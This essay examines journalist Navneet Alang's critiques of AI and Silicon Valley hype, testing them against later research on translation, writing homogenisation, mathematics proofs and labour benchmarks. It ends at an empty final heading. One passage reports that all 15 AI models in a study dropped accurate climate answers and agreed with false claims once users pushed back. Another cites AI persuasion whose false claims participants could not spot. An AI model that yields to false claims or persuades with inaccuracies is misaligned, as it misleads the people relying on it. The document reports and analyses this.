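# Navneet Alang's critique of AI hype and Silicon Valley's promises

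## Who is Navneet Alang, and what did he say about Silicon Valley before ChatGPT?

Navneet Alang is a Canadian journalist and cultural critic in Toronto who writes about technology, food and identity. He has argued for years that Silicon Valley promises more than its products can deliver. He applied that argument to artificial intelligence in *AI Is a False God*, a 2024 essay for the Canadian magazine The Walrus.

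Alang's critique is mostly about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content from patterns learned in existing data. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Hype, as critics like Alang use the word, means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence, often made by people who profit if others believe them. Techno-utopianism is the belief that technology alone leads to a better society. Alang was criticizing both before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and two of his columns from those years made claims about AI and language that researchers have since tested.

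### Career

Alang finished a doctorate in English at York University in Toronto in 2016, and his technology columns draw more on literary theory than on engineering or economics. He has written for The Atlantic, the Globe and Mail, New York Magazine and The Walrus, and has taught journalism students a course in critical and opinion writing. He describes himself as Punjabi, Sikh and Indo-Canadian in *Singh is an inspiration, but he must go* (2024), a Toronto Star column about the politician Jagmeet Singh.

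Alang's current job at the Star is slightly unclear. York University's alumni profile, *Navneet Alang*, lists him as a team editor. Toronto Metropolitan University's staff profile, *Dr. Navneet Alang*, lists him as a contributing columnist and includes a course from fall 2024. The editor job is probably more recent, but York's profile is undated.

The relevant columns come from The Week, a news magazine Alang wrote for regularly in the late 2010s. The headlines on his articles suggest that he did not dislike technology on principle, though they are thin evidence because editors often write them. The magazine's list of his articles, *Navneet Alang*, includes "Technology did more good than harm this decade", and its 2017 entries include "In praise of Twitter's new 280-character limit" and "The iPad is still the future". The 2018 entries include both "Beware the new military-technology complex"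 and "Tech needs more flagrant ripoffs".

### Tesla's Model 3 and the wish to skip politics

Alang wrote *Tesla's Model 3 is blindingly overhyped* in 2017, days after Tesla launched its first mass-market car, which started at $35,000. Reviewers had raved about the dashboard, which replaced dials and switches with a single 15-inch screen, and Wired had said the car would be the "iPhone of the car world". Alang found the Model 3 good-looking, but replied that it "is just a car".

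Alang argues that praise of this kind exists to make people want the object, and that people who are busy wanting something do not look for its drawbacks. They had welcomed social networks and smartphones in the same spirit and found out about surveillance, polarization and addiction afterwards. He describes new technology as a new set of conditions, from which some good things come, some bad, and many that are neither. An electric car does nothing about urban sprawl, congestion or city planning that puts drivers first, and it might make all of them worse by making driving fashionable again.

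His other argument goes further and anticipates his later writing about AI. He asks why people were so fascinated by Elon Musk's grander schemes, and attributes the fascination to a "naïve desire for tech to upend and supersede our problems". The Hyperloop, Musk's proposed high-speed tube, let people skip the question of why governments would not pay for high-speed rail. Tunnels under Los Angeles let them avoid arguing about transit budgets. In each case, a political dispute seemed to become an engineering problem for someone else to solve. Alang later adopted the term "tech solutionism" for this habit.

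Alang cites an investor, Jason Calacanis, who kept praising the Model 3 as something that would save people from climate change, and he treats the praise as an example of techno-utopianism. But he never discusses emissions. Electric cars don't fix sprawl or congestion, which are real problems, but cutting exhaust was the main practical reason to buy one, and the column doesn't make clear whether Alang thought that reason was wrong, exaggerated or irrelevant to his point. He also offers no evidence that hype kept people from seeing the harms of social media, which they may have missed because nobody could yet have known about them.

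### Microsoft's translation test

In March 2018, Microsoft said that its researchers had built a system that translated Chinese news into English as well as a person could. Alang responded with *Microsoft's translation treason*. The title comes from a professor of his who used to say that all translation is treason, because some meaning always gets lost.

The column is more open to AI than its title suggests. The pace of improvement surprised Alang, and he expected machine translation to keep getting better and perhaps to handle context, jokes and proverbs. He even wondered whether AI might free people from the idea that art has to come from a brilliant artist. But the test used only news, which he described as assertions of fact, and it seemed unlikely to him that AI would manage poetry "soon, if ever".

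Alang wrote, incorrectly, that Microsoft had compared its system's results with those of bilingual evaluators. The evaluators judged the translations, and a vendor supplied the human ones. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) took about 2,000 news sentences from a standard test set and hired bilingual crowd workers to score translations of them. Each worker saw a Chinese sentence and one English version, without knowing who or what had produced it, and used a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The team defined "human parity" as no statistically significant difference between the machine's scores and the human translator's. Over six rounds, it collected at least 25,200 scores for nine sets of translations. In the main comparison, Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the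 human translations 68.5.

That is parity by the team's own definition, and Hassan and colleagues did not claim that the result would carry over to other languages or kinds of text. In Microsoft's announcement, the research manager Arul Menezes described Chinese-English news as a "best-case situation" for data, and another researcher admitted that nobody knew whether machines would ever match a human translator's lyricism. The same experiment also tested the translation services available to the public at the time, which did a good deal worse than the research system. Microsoft's scored 56.0 and Google's 54.1.

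Alang was right to be sceptical, then, but the test had bigger weaknesses than its choice of news. Five months later, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) re-examined Microsoft's published data in *Attaining the Unattainable?* and found that half of the "Chinese" sentences were originally written in English. Human translators had translated them into Chinese for the test set, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so this half was easier. Microsoft's workers had also judged each sentence on its own, out of order, which hides mistakes that only show up across a whole article.

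Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers rank the translations again, this time in order and with the neighbouring sentences in view. The judges clearly preferred the human version for text originally written in Chinese. For text originally written in English, they ranked Microsoft's version slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The professionals saw a wide gap between human and machine, while the non-professionals saw a smaller one that was not statistically significant. Five judges is a small panel, but Läubli and colleagues (2018) provided supporting evidence in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, where evaluators preferred the human translation more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read single sentences.

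The 2018 claim was premature even for news, but relying on that now would be a mistake because the systems have changed so much since.

### Novels and poems since then

Novels are much harder to translate than news, but by 2026 machines were translating them respectably. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 avid readers to compare published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions drafted, reviewed and revised by AI agents. Each reader read about 30 pages of a book in both versions, then compared them side by side in short passages.

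After reading the long excerpts, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, too slim a margin to rule out chance. When they compared passages side by side, they preferred it in 522 of 772, which was statistically significant. The machine translation's quality also varied more within a single book. However, readers correctly identified the machine version only 17 times in 30, hardly better than chance, and they tended to favour whichever version they believed was human. Some of the remaining preference for the human translation may therefore come from that belief.

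Other results are mixed. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow matters*, found that readers in blind evaluations often preferred the output of two AI systems to professional literary translations, particularly for fluency, although one system sometimes added material that was not in the original. In Liu's *When AI translations fall flat* (2026), however, 187 students rated published translations of Chinese prose more vivid and more moving than AI versions. Liu's experiment is weaker evidence about current systems because it used DeepSeek-V2 and ChatGPT-4.0, both old by 2026. Its readers were also Chinese students of English, whereas such translations are normally meant for people who cannot read the original. Sixth Tone, in *Did AI Find Murakami's Voice?* (2026), reported that a literature undergraduate's AI tool had produced a near-perfect Mandarin version of Haruki Murakami's new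 novel in four hours.

Alang's forecast was about poetry, though, where machines have further to go. Klumpp (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of Rhyme and Metre in LLM-generated Translations of Poetry*, had five LLMs translate all 154 of Shakespeare's sonnets into German and compared the results with five human translations from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Software measured how far the stresses in each line strayed from Shakespeare's metre, whether the right pairs of lines rhymed, and how much of the literal meaning survived. When Klumpp told one of the models, GPT-4o, to improve the form of its own draft, its metre came about as close to the original as the human translators' did. No model matched the human translators on rhyme under any instruction. Pushing the models to follow the form more strictly also often produced bad grammar or lines that made no sense.

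By the same measures, human translators gave up more of the literal meaning than the machines did, in order to keep the verse intact. Klumpp tried the revision method, the best technique, only on GPT-4o and not on GPT-5, the newer model and the best system in the study.

Rhyme and metre are also the parts of a poem that can be counted, and there is less evidence about the rest. Jiao and Sun (2026), in *From Shijing to English and German*, tested LLMs on the *Book of Songs*, a collection of early Chinese poetry, and concluded that strong models still struggled with precision of meaning and aesthetic quality, more so in German than in English. Alang's view also still has defenders. Shandilya, in *The art of literary translation exposes the limits of AI* (2026), argued in July that the poem is a frontier AI might never cross.

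How well Alang's forecast has held up depends on what he meant by "something like that". If he meant that AI would not produce a recognisable verse translation any time soon, he was wrong within about seven years. If he meant one as good as a skilled human translator's, the published tests still support him, but they used models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. Doubting in 2018 that AI would do this "soon" was defensible, but "if ever" looks likely to be wrong, given how much of the gap has closed since then.

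### Smart Compose and the pull toward sameness

Alang made his most theoretical argument about Smart Compose, a modest Google feature that suggests the next few words as a person types. In 2019 Google announced that it would bring the feature from Gmail to Google Docs. In *Google wants to finish your sentences. That's a problem*, Alang admitted that he used it constantly, because for dull emails it tended to offer exactly what he needed. This unnerved him, and he wondered whether everyone would end up using the same stock phrases, such as "circling back" or hoping the recipient is well.

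Alang borrowed his framework from Mikhail Bakhtin, a Russian literary theorist of the early twentieth century. Bakhtin thought that centripetal forces, which come from structures of power, pull any language toward one standard form, while centrifugal forces, such as folk culture and marginal voices, pull it apart into many. Alang placed algorithms with the centripetal forces. Machine learning takes what people have already written and suggests it back to them. If they accept, the next system has more of the same to learn from, so the tool will "inevitably" offer phrasing that others already use. He conceded that no single feature would change a language and that writers could resist.

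The experiment closest to his example supports him. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short pieces in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with the tab key, much as in Gmail.

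Indian and American essays averaged 0.48 without the model's suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Indian writers shifted toward American style more than American writers shifted toward Indian style. Part of this shift came from content, because the model kept suggesting pizza and Christmas, but the leave emails also converged, and they mentioned no national dishes. A simple classifier could tell Indian from American emails 83 percent of the time when people wrote alone and only 60 percent when they had the suggestions.

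This fits Bakhtin better than it fits Alang's account of the mechanism. A feedback loop on its own would pull everyone's writing toward the average. Agarwal and colleagues found a pull toward the usage of the richer and more heavily represented country, which is closer to what Bakhtin meant by power. The suggestions did help writers in both countries finish about a third faster.

A similar effect has appeared outside the laboratory. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared countries where a petition site had introduced an AI writing tool with countries where it had not. Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23 percent of the earlier level. The literature review in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, cites earlier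 experiments that found the same effect in argumentative essays and short stories. AI ideas made each story better but also made the stories more alike, which helps explain why a writer might not notice anything wrong.

The kind of help an AI gives seems to affect how much people's writing resembles its own. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) compared what 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion, measuring how closely their text matched the AI's. In an analytical task, where the AI supplied a complete answer, people's wording moved closer to the AI's. In a creative task, where it offered only a scaffold, the effect was smaller, and only one of the four measures, similarity in sentiment, rose significantly.

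One recent experiment found no effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers gave some students access to AI for an essay and compared how similar the essays were within each group. The similarity score was 0.788 in the group without AI, and the group with AI differed by only 0.003. A week later, all the students wrote again without AI, and the groups still showed no difference in similarity. The students worked from the same reading material and their essays were already very alike, so there may have been little variety to lose. Even so, the result counts against "inevitably". AI help often makes people's writing modestly more alike, by an amount that depends on the task and the tool. None of these studies followed writers long enough to show whether the loop Alang described reinforces itself.

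## What does he think generative AI can and cannot do, and has he been right?

Alang is harder on the people who sell AI than on AI itself. Two months after ChatGPT came out, he wrote in a Toronto Star column, *The fight over the future of AI* (January 2023), that the chatbot might be "both underappreciated and overhyped at the same time". He thought it was nowhere near truly intelligent and complained that it gave false information in an authoritative tone. But he also thought AI might be "the next big thing", though he admitted the tech industry had made that phrase nearly meaningless. He had asked ChatGPT about the ills of English colonialism and found the answer remarkably complete.

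He took the technology seriously because it automated "some parts of human thinking: simple analysis, synthesis, aggregation". He expected it to threaten Google's search business and to change office work, for instance by letting people ask PowerPoint to build a presentation from their notes. He was right about office work. When he visited Microsoft in March 2024, the company was showing journalists AI that summarized meetings and sorted email. But "simple" now understates the analysis the technology can do.

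### Fluent text and a false biography

Alang gave a fuller account of AI's abilities in *AI Is a False God* (2024). He had asked ChatGPT for a story about a sentient cloud who was sad that the sun was out, and it produced a children's fable in which Nimbus the cloud makes peace with the sunny day. Alang wouldn't quite call the story good, but it seemed surprisingly human to him. Robin Zebrowski, a cognitive scientist at Beloit College, told him that people assume fluent text comes from a mind because, until now, everything they had met that used language had one. The Turing test relies on the same link between language and mind, since a computer passes by convincing enough human questioners, through text alone, that it is a person.

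Alang thinks the assumption is a mistake. An LLM breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents them as numbers, and learns how they relate. It can therefore produce a sentence that sounds right but is false. His example was the biography ChatGPT wrote of him, which gave his birthplace as India, his university as Carleton and his degree as journalism. He was born in the UK and studied English at York. He concluded that ChatGPT prioritized matching the right pattern over giving the right response.

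Later research supports part of this explanation. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about things that do not exist, cites a well-established finding that models are more likely to invent facts about subjects that appear rarely in their training data. That probably explains why ChatGPT did well on English colonialism and badly on a Toronto columnist. But the paper also attributes invented facts to training methods that encourage models to answer even when they are unsure, a cause Alang leaves out. Developers can change what they reward, so errors like the false biography are not simply an unavoidable result of learning from patterns.

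### Can recombination produce anything new?

Alang is most generous to AI when he considers whether people also think by recombination. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida held that each word gets its meaning from other words, much as a dictionary defines words with more words. The Russian scholar Vladimir Propp broke folktales down into standard parts, which a writer or a chatbot could reassemble into a story about a cloud. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Macquarie University in Sydney, gave Alang the example of a pet fish. People form this concept by keeping some features of pets and of fish and dropping others. AI does something similar when it paints Toronto's skyline in the style of the impressionists.

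Alang concluded that human thought and machine pattern-matching may differ less sharply than people like to believe. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion, a few paragraphs earlier, that chatbots write lifeless prose because they use language without thinking. The two views could be consistent if the "thinking" that chatbots lack involves feeling, but he doesn't explain what he means by the word.

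Mathematics now offers a much harder test than a pet fish. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released full or partial AI solutions to 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns optimization problems such as Max Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Fast methods can find decent answers to such problems, but the conjecture implies that for many of them, doing even slightly better than a standard method is NP-hard, meaning that almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it.

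Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked toward a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the "long code" and "short code" already known in her field. A code in this sense stores information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can reveal errors. She had hoped for a proof based on a more natural code and still thought one might exist.

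This was one of many successes. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reviewed the whole release and found that only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by a long search. Most were general proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it failed on most of them, and the company counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an extension of probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. Aaronson reported the news in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an ironic reference to a 2021 term used to disparage language models.

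The idea that AI recombines what it has learned is too loose for any of this to refute. A new code is made of older mathematics even when a human invents it. Still, the proofs do rule out a conclusion that readers might draw from the idea, that recombination yields only variations on what people have already done. Alang didn't quite draw that conclusion in the essay, where he allowed that AI could "create what hasn't existed before". But his 2023 description of AI as simple analysis and aggregation no longer fits.

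Moshkovitz also found the paper "so horribly written" that she could not read it without AI help, and she called many of its citations irrelevant. Alang's biography was nearly the reverse, convincing in form but false in content. The difference may arise because the Unique Games proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, while there is no comparable way to check an account of a columnist's life.

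### Will, desire and the body

Kristin Andrews, a philosopher at York University who studies animal minds, told Alang that animals do many cognitive tasks, such as recognizing objects or remembering how to get food, without necessarily being self-aware. By that standard, AI may count as intelligent. Andrews added that nothing suggests it has an identity, a will or desires.

From this, Alang argues more broadly that much of human desire comes from having a body, and that desire affects both what people think and why they think at all. People try to solve an economic crisis or fight racism because they feel responsible for others. An AI model can learn from billions of data points but cannot determine whether any of them is good, and he sees "no reason to believe it will".

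Mathematical proofs and work benchmarks can't settle whether he is right, but they do bear on a stronger claim that is easy to confuse with his, that original thought requires wanting something. Moshkovitz cared about the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career. Whatever went on inside OpenAI's model, it got the conjecture from a list and found the proof without having spent years caring about it. But people chose the list, and Alang could fairly reply that he was talking about deciding which questions matter.

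Zebrowski told Alang that nobody can put a computer program into a robot's head and "have an embodied thing". General-purpose models have since become fairly good at operating robots. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 29.8 percent, according to figures from Anthropic that Hinchcliffe (2026) cites in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. But Zebrowski was making a point about how living in a body shapes thought, and skill at moving simulated arms doesn't show that a model's thought has been shaped that way.

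Alang's claim about moral judgment could mean two things. If he means that AI can't produce a sensible answer to a moral question, researchers could test that, but he offers no test. If he means that nothing matters to the AI when it answers, a good answer would not prove him wrong. He also assumes that moral evaluation comes from "subjectivity, dignity, interiority, desire" and not from reasoning. Followers of Kant, who think reason alone can establish duties, would reject that assumption.

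One recent finding fits Alang's picture of a system with no stake in what it tells people. *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, in research backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models tested gave accurate answers about climate change and then abandoned them when users pushed back. But people have desires and also give way under pressure, so the finding doesn't show that the models lack desires. The study also concerned facts, so it is at best indirect evidence about morals.

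### Two days at Microsoft

In March 2024 Alang spent two days at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, on an "Innovation Campus Tour" that the company arranged for journalists from around the world. The tour included talks, demonstrations, meals and a hotel of the kind he said writers usually can't afford. Seth Juarez, a Microsoft manager, compared AI to the move from shovel to tractor and said it would "level up humanity".

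Alang was impressed when Saqib Shaikh, who is blind, presented Seeing AI, an app that describes what a phone's camera is pointing at. He also liked the idea of using AI to preserve dying languages or scan for tumours. But most of what AI seemed to do best was routine work, such as reconciling financial statements, transcribing meetings and triaging email. He concluded that AI would probably make existing work slightly more efficient, and that the time people saved would fill up with more work.

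A company tour is a weak basis for a conclusion about a whole technology. Alang was open about Microsoft's hospitality, and it clearly didn't make him enthusiastic. The larger problem is that Microsoft makes its money from office software, so it naturally showed visitors AI that does office tasks. The tour also showed only what AI could do at the time, and AI's ability to do paid work has changed a great deal since.

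The best measure of that change is the Remote Labor Index, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced in 2025. It contains 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, from fields such as design, software and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

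In October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues published *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the benchmark's projects to a professional standard. Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, about twice the score of any rival in Anthropic's comparison. An agent that can complete two in five of these projects can do much more than organize someone's inbox.

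The index does not measure whole jobs, as Hinchcliffe points out, and tests closer to ordinary employment give less dramatic results. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tried models on tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the two best models scored 65 percent on average against Epoch's standards for human work. Hong then tried six models, including Fable 5.2, and found that none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

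For people who work alongside AI, "slightly" already looks too low in at least one case. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the AI evaluator METR reported a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The experiment covered only one technical task, but it compared one AI model with another, so any gain from using the older model instead of no AI would be additional.

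Alang's summary was a fair description of what he saw in 2024, but it was wrong about what AI would soon be able to do. It has proved more accurate about the economy. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade.

His prediction that automation would lead to more work also has a little support. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study done with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. But clients may just be more likely to use AI on bigger projects, and both companies have an interest in showing that AI creates work.

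### His forecasts

In the essay, Alang expected AI to produce "fascinating, useful results" in biology and physics, where there is more data than humans can handle. He thought that in ten or twenty years AI would be more advanced and would perhaps "finally write a decent essay", but would probably still suffer from inaccuracy, hallucination (inventing facts) and bias. He imagined stepping outside with an AI assistant whispering in his ear and finding the same cracked sidewalks and bad traffic, and life only slightly different.

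He was right about science, though it was a safe prediction because AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was already well known in 2024. He seems not to have expected chatbots to contribute alongside specialized tools. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using LLMs almost as often as tools like AlphaFold, although much of that use is for reading, writing and coding. In physics, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems about black holes. Those problems were theoretical, whereas Alang had in mind the sifting of huge datasets.

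His forecast about errors still holds, but there has been more progress than his tone suggested. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the remaining weaknesses of Fable 5.2 were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent on one benchmark of factual questions, the lowest among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models hallucinated on 58 to 88 percent of questions about US federal court cases. The two tests differ too much to give a rate of improvement.

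Other 2026 figures are worse:

- Leading models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57 percent of cases, Randall (2026) reported in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*.
- Five models invented the names of software packages in 3.6 to 5.0 percent of mentions, and the best was no better than the best model of 2024, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). These were mostly small or older models, not the strongest of the year.
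- The British charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it reported mostly accurate answers, but some were out of date and some changed from one day to the next.

Voss also cites a tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. More lawyers were using AI, so the increase doesn't mean that models got worse, but it does show that the number of errors can grow while the error rate falls. Whether Alang's forecast holds until 2034 depends on what he would accept as a solution. If AI has to stop making mistakes altogether, he will almost certainly be right, though people don't meet that standard either. He could be wrong well before 2034 if AI only has to be more reliable than a careful person.

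There is less evidence on bias. Alang's example came from Damien Williams, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, who pointed out that AI asked for a picture of a doctor yelling at a nurse will make the doctor a man and the nurse a woman. Google had tried to correct for this kind of bias, and its Gemini chatbot produced racially diverse Nazis. The problem was subtler in the 2024 experiment, where GPT-4o's suggestions pulled Indian writers toward American habits. Full Fact found a similar problem within the UK, where chatbots presented the rules of one part of the country as if they applied in all of it.

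AI can probably already write the "decent essay", sooner than expected. The evidence is indirect. Mollick had Fable 5.2 do original academic research, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called "actually interesting and useful" in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

Alang's forecast about daily life was for 2034 at the earliest, so it is too soon to judge. Mowshowitz offers slight support for it. He found Fable 5.2 no better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for "a thousand household uses", so progress on the hardest tasks may not be noticeable at home. But Alang chose examples that suit his forecast. Sidewalks and traffic depend mostly on city governments, so better AI probably wouldn't change them much. If he had made the same forecast of "only slightly differently" about pure mathematics, it would have been wrong within two and a half years.

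## Why does he think more intelligence will not fix social problems, and who gains from the promise?

Alang thinks societies already know how to ease many of their worst problems but fail to do so for political reasons. More intelligence, human or artificial, would not remove those reasons. Companies selling AI profit from the belief that more intelligence will solve these problems, and he fears that people who believe this will let software make decisions it should not make.

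### What Barry and Altman promised

Alang's first example of the promise comes from Chris Barry, the president of Microsoft Canada, who called AI "a societal shift" that was carrying everyone toward a future built around innovation. The line also appears in Microsoft's *AI in Canada* (2023), a blog post introducing a policy paper. Barry is more cautious in the rest of the post, calling regulation crucial and describing AI as a tool that people have to guide. The post is still marketing, and several of its success stories are Microsoft's own products or partnerships.

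Alang also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Stanford audience he didn't really care if the company spent $50 billion a year. Alang's account is accurate but leaves out Altman's conditions. In the transcript, Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), the interviewer asks whether burning $520 million in a year worries him. Altman replies that he doesn't care whether the figure is $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion, as long as OpenAI eventually creates far more value for society than that and can find a way to pay its bills. This makes the remark less reckless, though he doesn't say how anyone would measure the value.

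Alang's closing image of an AI assistant and the same old cracked sidewalks resembles what Altman, one of his main targets, had predicted elsewhere in the talk a month earlier. Asked to imagine 2030 after great success, Altman said that people would have "abundant intelligence" and also that "life goes on". He could picture AI with PhD-level ability in every field and no detectable change in global economic growth for years afterwards, though he expected larger changes in the long term.

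### Intelligence as a dial

Alang objects mainly to the idea of intelligence as "a capacity on a dial that can simply be turned up and up". He calls this tech solutionism, the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for treating social and political problems as technical ones that better tools can solve. He had noticed the same habit in Elon Musk's admirers in 2017.

His best example comes from a book Microsoft gave its visitors, which described using machine learning to predict where to put solar panels in India. Alang found this encouraging, but he argues that knowing the best sites doesn't provide the money to build on them or overcome the interests that stand in the way. Homelessness is similar, since everyone already knows that it falls when there are more and cheaper homes. He concludes that progress on such problems will be held back by "what holds everything back: us".

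Alang's argument works only if intelligence isn't what is scarce, and he asserts this more than he shows it. He gives no evidence about what has slowed solar power in India. He names money as one obstacle, but if engineers use AI to design a cheaper solar panel or a cheaper way to build an apartment block, a government needs less money and less political courage to approve it. Finding a housing policy that homeowners won't block is also partly an intellectual problem, even if everyone agrees on the goal.

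In a small example from Barry's post, the city of Kelowna, British Columbia, was developing AI tools with the target of speeding up building permits by 20 to 30 percent. Faster permits don't help where zoning forbids the building. But slow paperwork adds to the cost of housing, and a city can speed it up without anyone having to win an ideological contest.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Alang finds the most extreme version of solutionism in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Marc Andreessen, a billionaire venture capitalist who helped create the early web browsers, writes that there is "no material problem" that more technology cannot solve, a claim Alang quotes correctly. As evidence, Andreessen cites the Green Revolution for starvation, vaccines for pandemics, and the internet for isolation. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and writes that preventing AI that could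 have saved lives "is a form of murder".

The word "material" narrows the claim, which covers homelessness but probably not anti-immigrant sentiment, another of Alang's examples. Alang also says that Andreessen's list of enemies includes progressives. The manifesto attacks socialism, central planning and "know-it-all" experts, but it doesn't name progressives, and Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

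Andreessen also denies being political or utopian. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and he has a good case. The manifesto defends free markets and lists "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names of a "demoralization campaign", which is political by any ordinary standard. Its denial of utopianism appears in a section headed "Not Utopia, But Close Enough".

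Andreessen's example of nuclear power supports part of Alang's argument. He says that fission could have supplied almost unlimited clean energy, that President Nixon called for 1,000 plants, and that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" it. By his account, the technology existed and politics stopped it. The two men agree more than Alang admits about what blocks progress, but Andreessen wants governments to get out of the way, while Alang wants people to argue over how to distribute the benefits.

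### Where expertise is the shortage

Breast cancer screening is a good counterexample to the idea that people always know what to do and just fail to do it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but the country has too few breast radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to usual or AI-supported screening. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

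AI improved breast cancer screening without any politician having to change their mind. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm. Doctors later found 82 cancers between screening rounds in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

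But Sweden already had a programme that regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said that a region mostly just has to add the software to its existing computer systems. A country without a screening programme would first need to pay for one, and Alang's argument applies again there. Mammography is also close to a best case for AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, names breast screening and colonoscopy as having the strongest evidence of benefit among tasks where AI flags something for a doctor to check.

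Alang himself listed more accurate tumour scans among the uses of AI he found hopeful. The trial therefore refutes the "everything" in his conclusion, but not his narrower point about housing or drug policy.

### Can AI change political will?

Alang treats political will as unaffected by AI, which looks doubtful now that AI can change people's political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy position before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

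When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even 1.9 points is a lot for one text conversation after ten months, and it could matter in a close referendum, such as one on housing. It would matter less against a landowner or a utility company whose interests don't depend on public opinion.

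The experiments also give Alang a new reason to worry about corporate power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could go to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their models argue for. They note that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer rivals. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. AI may well be able to create political will, but these results don't show that it is more likely to create the kind Alang wants.

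### Who gains

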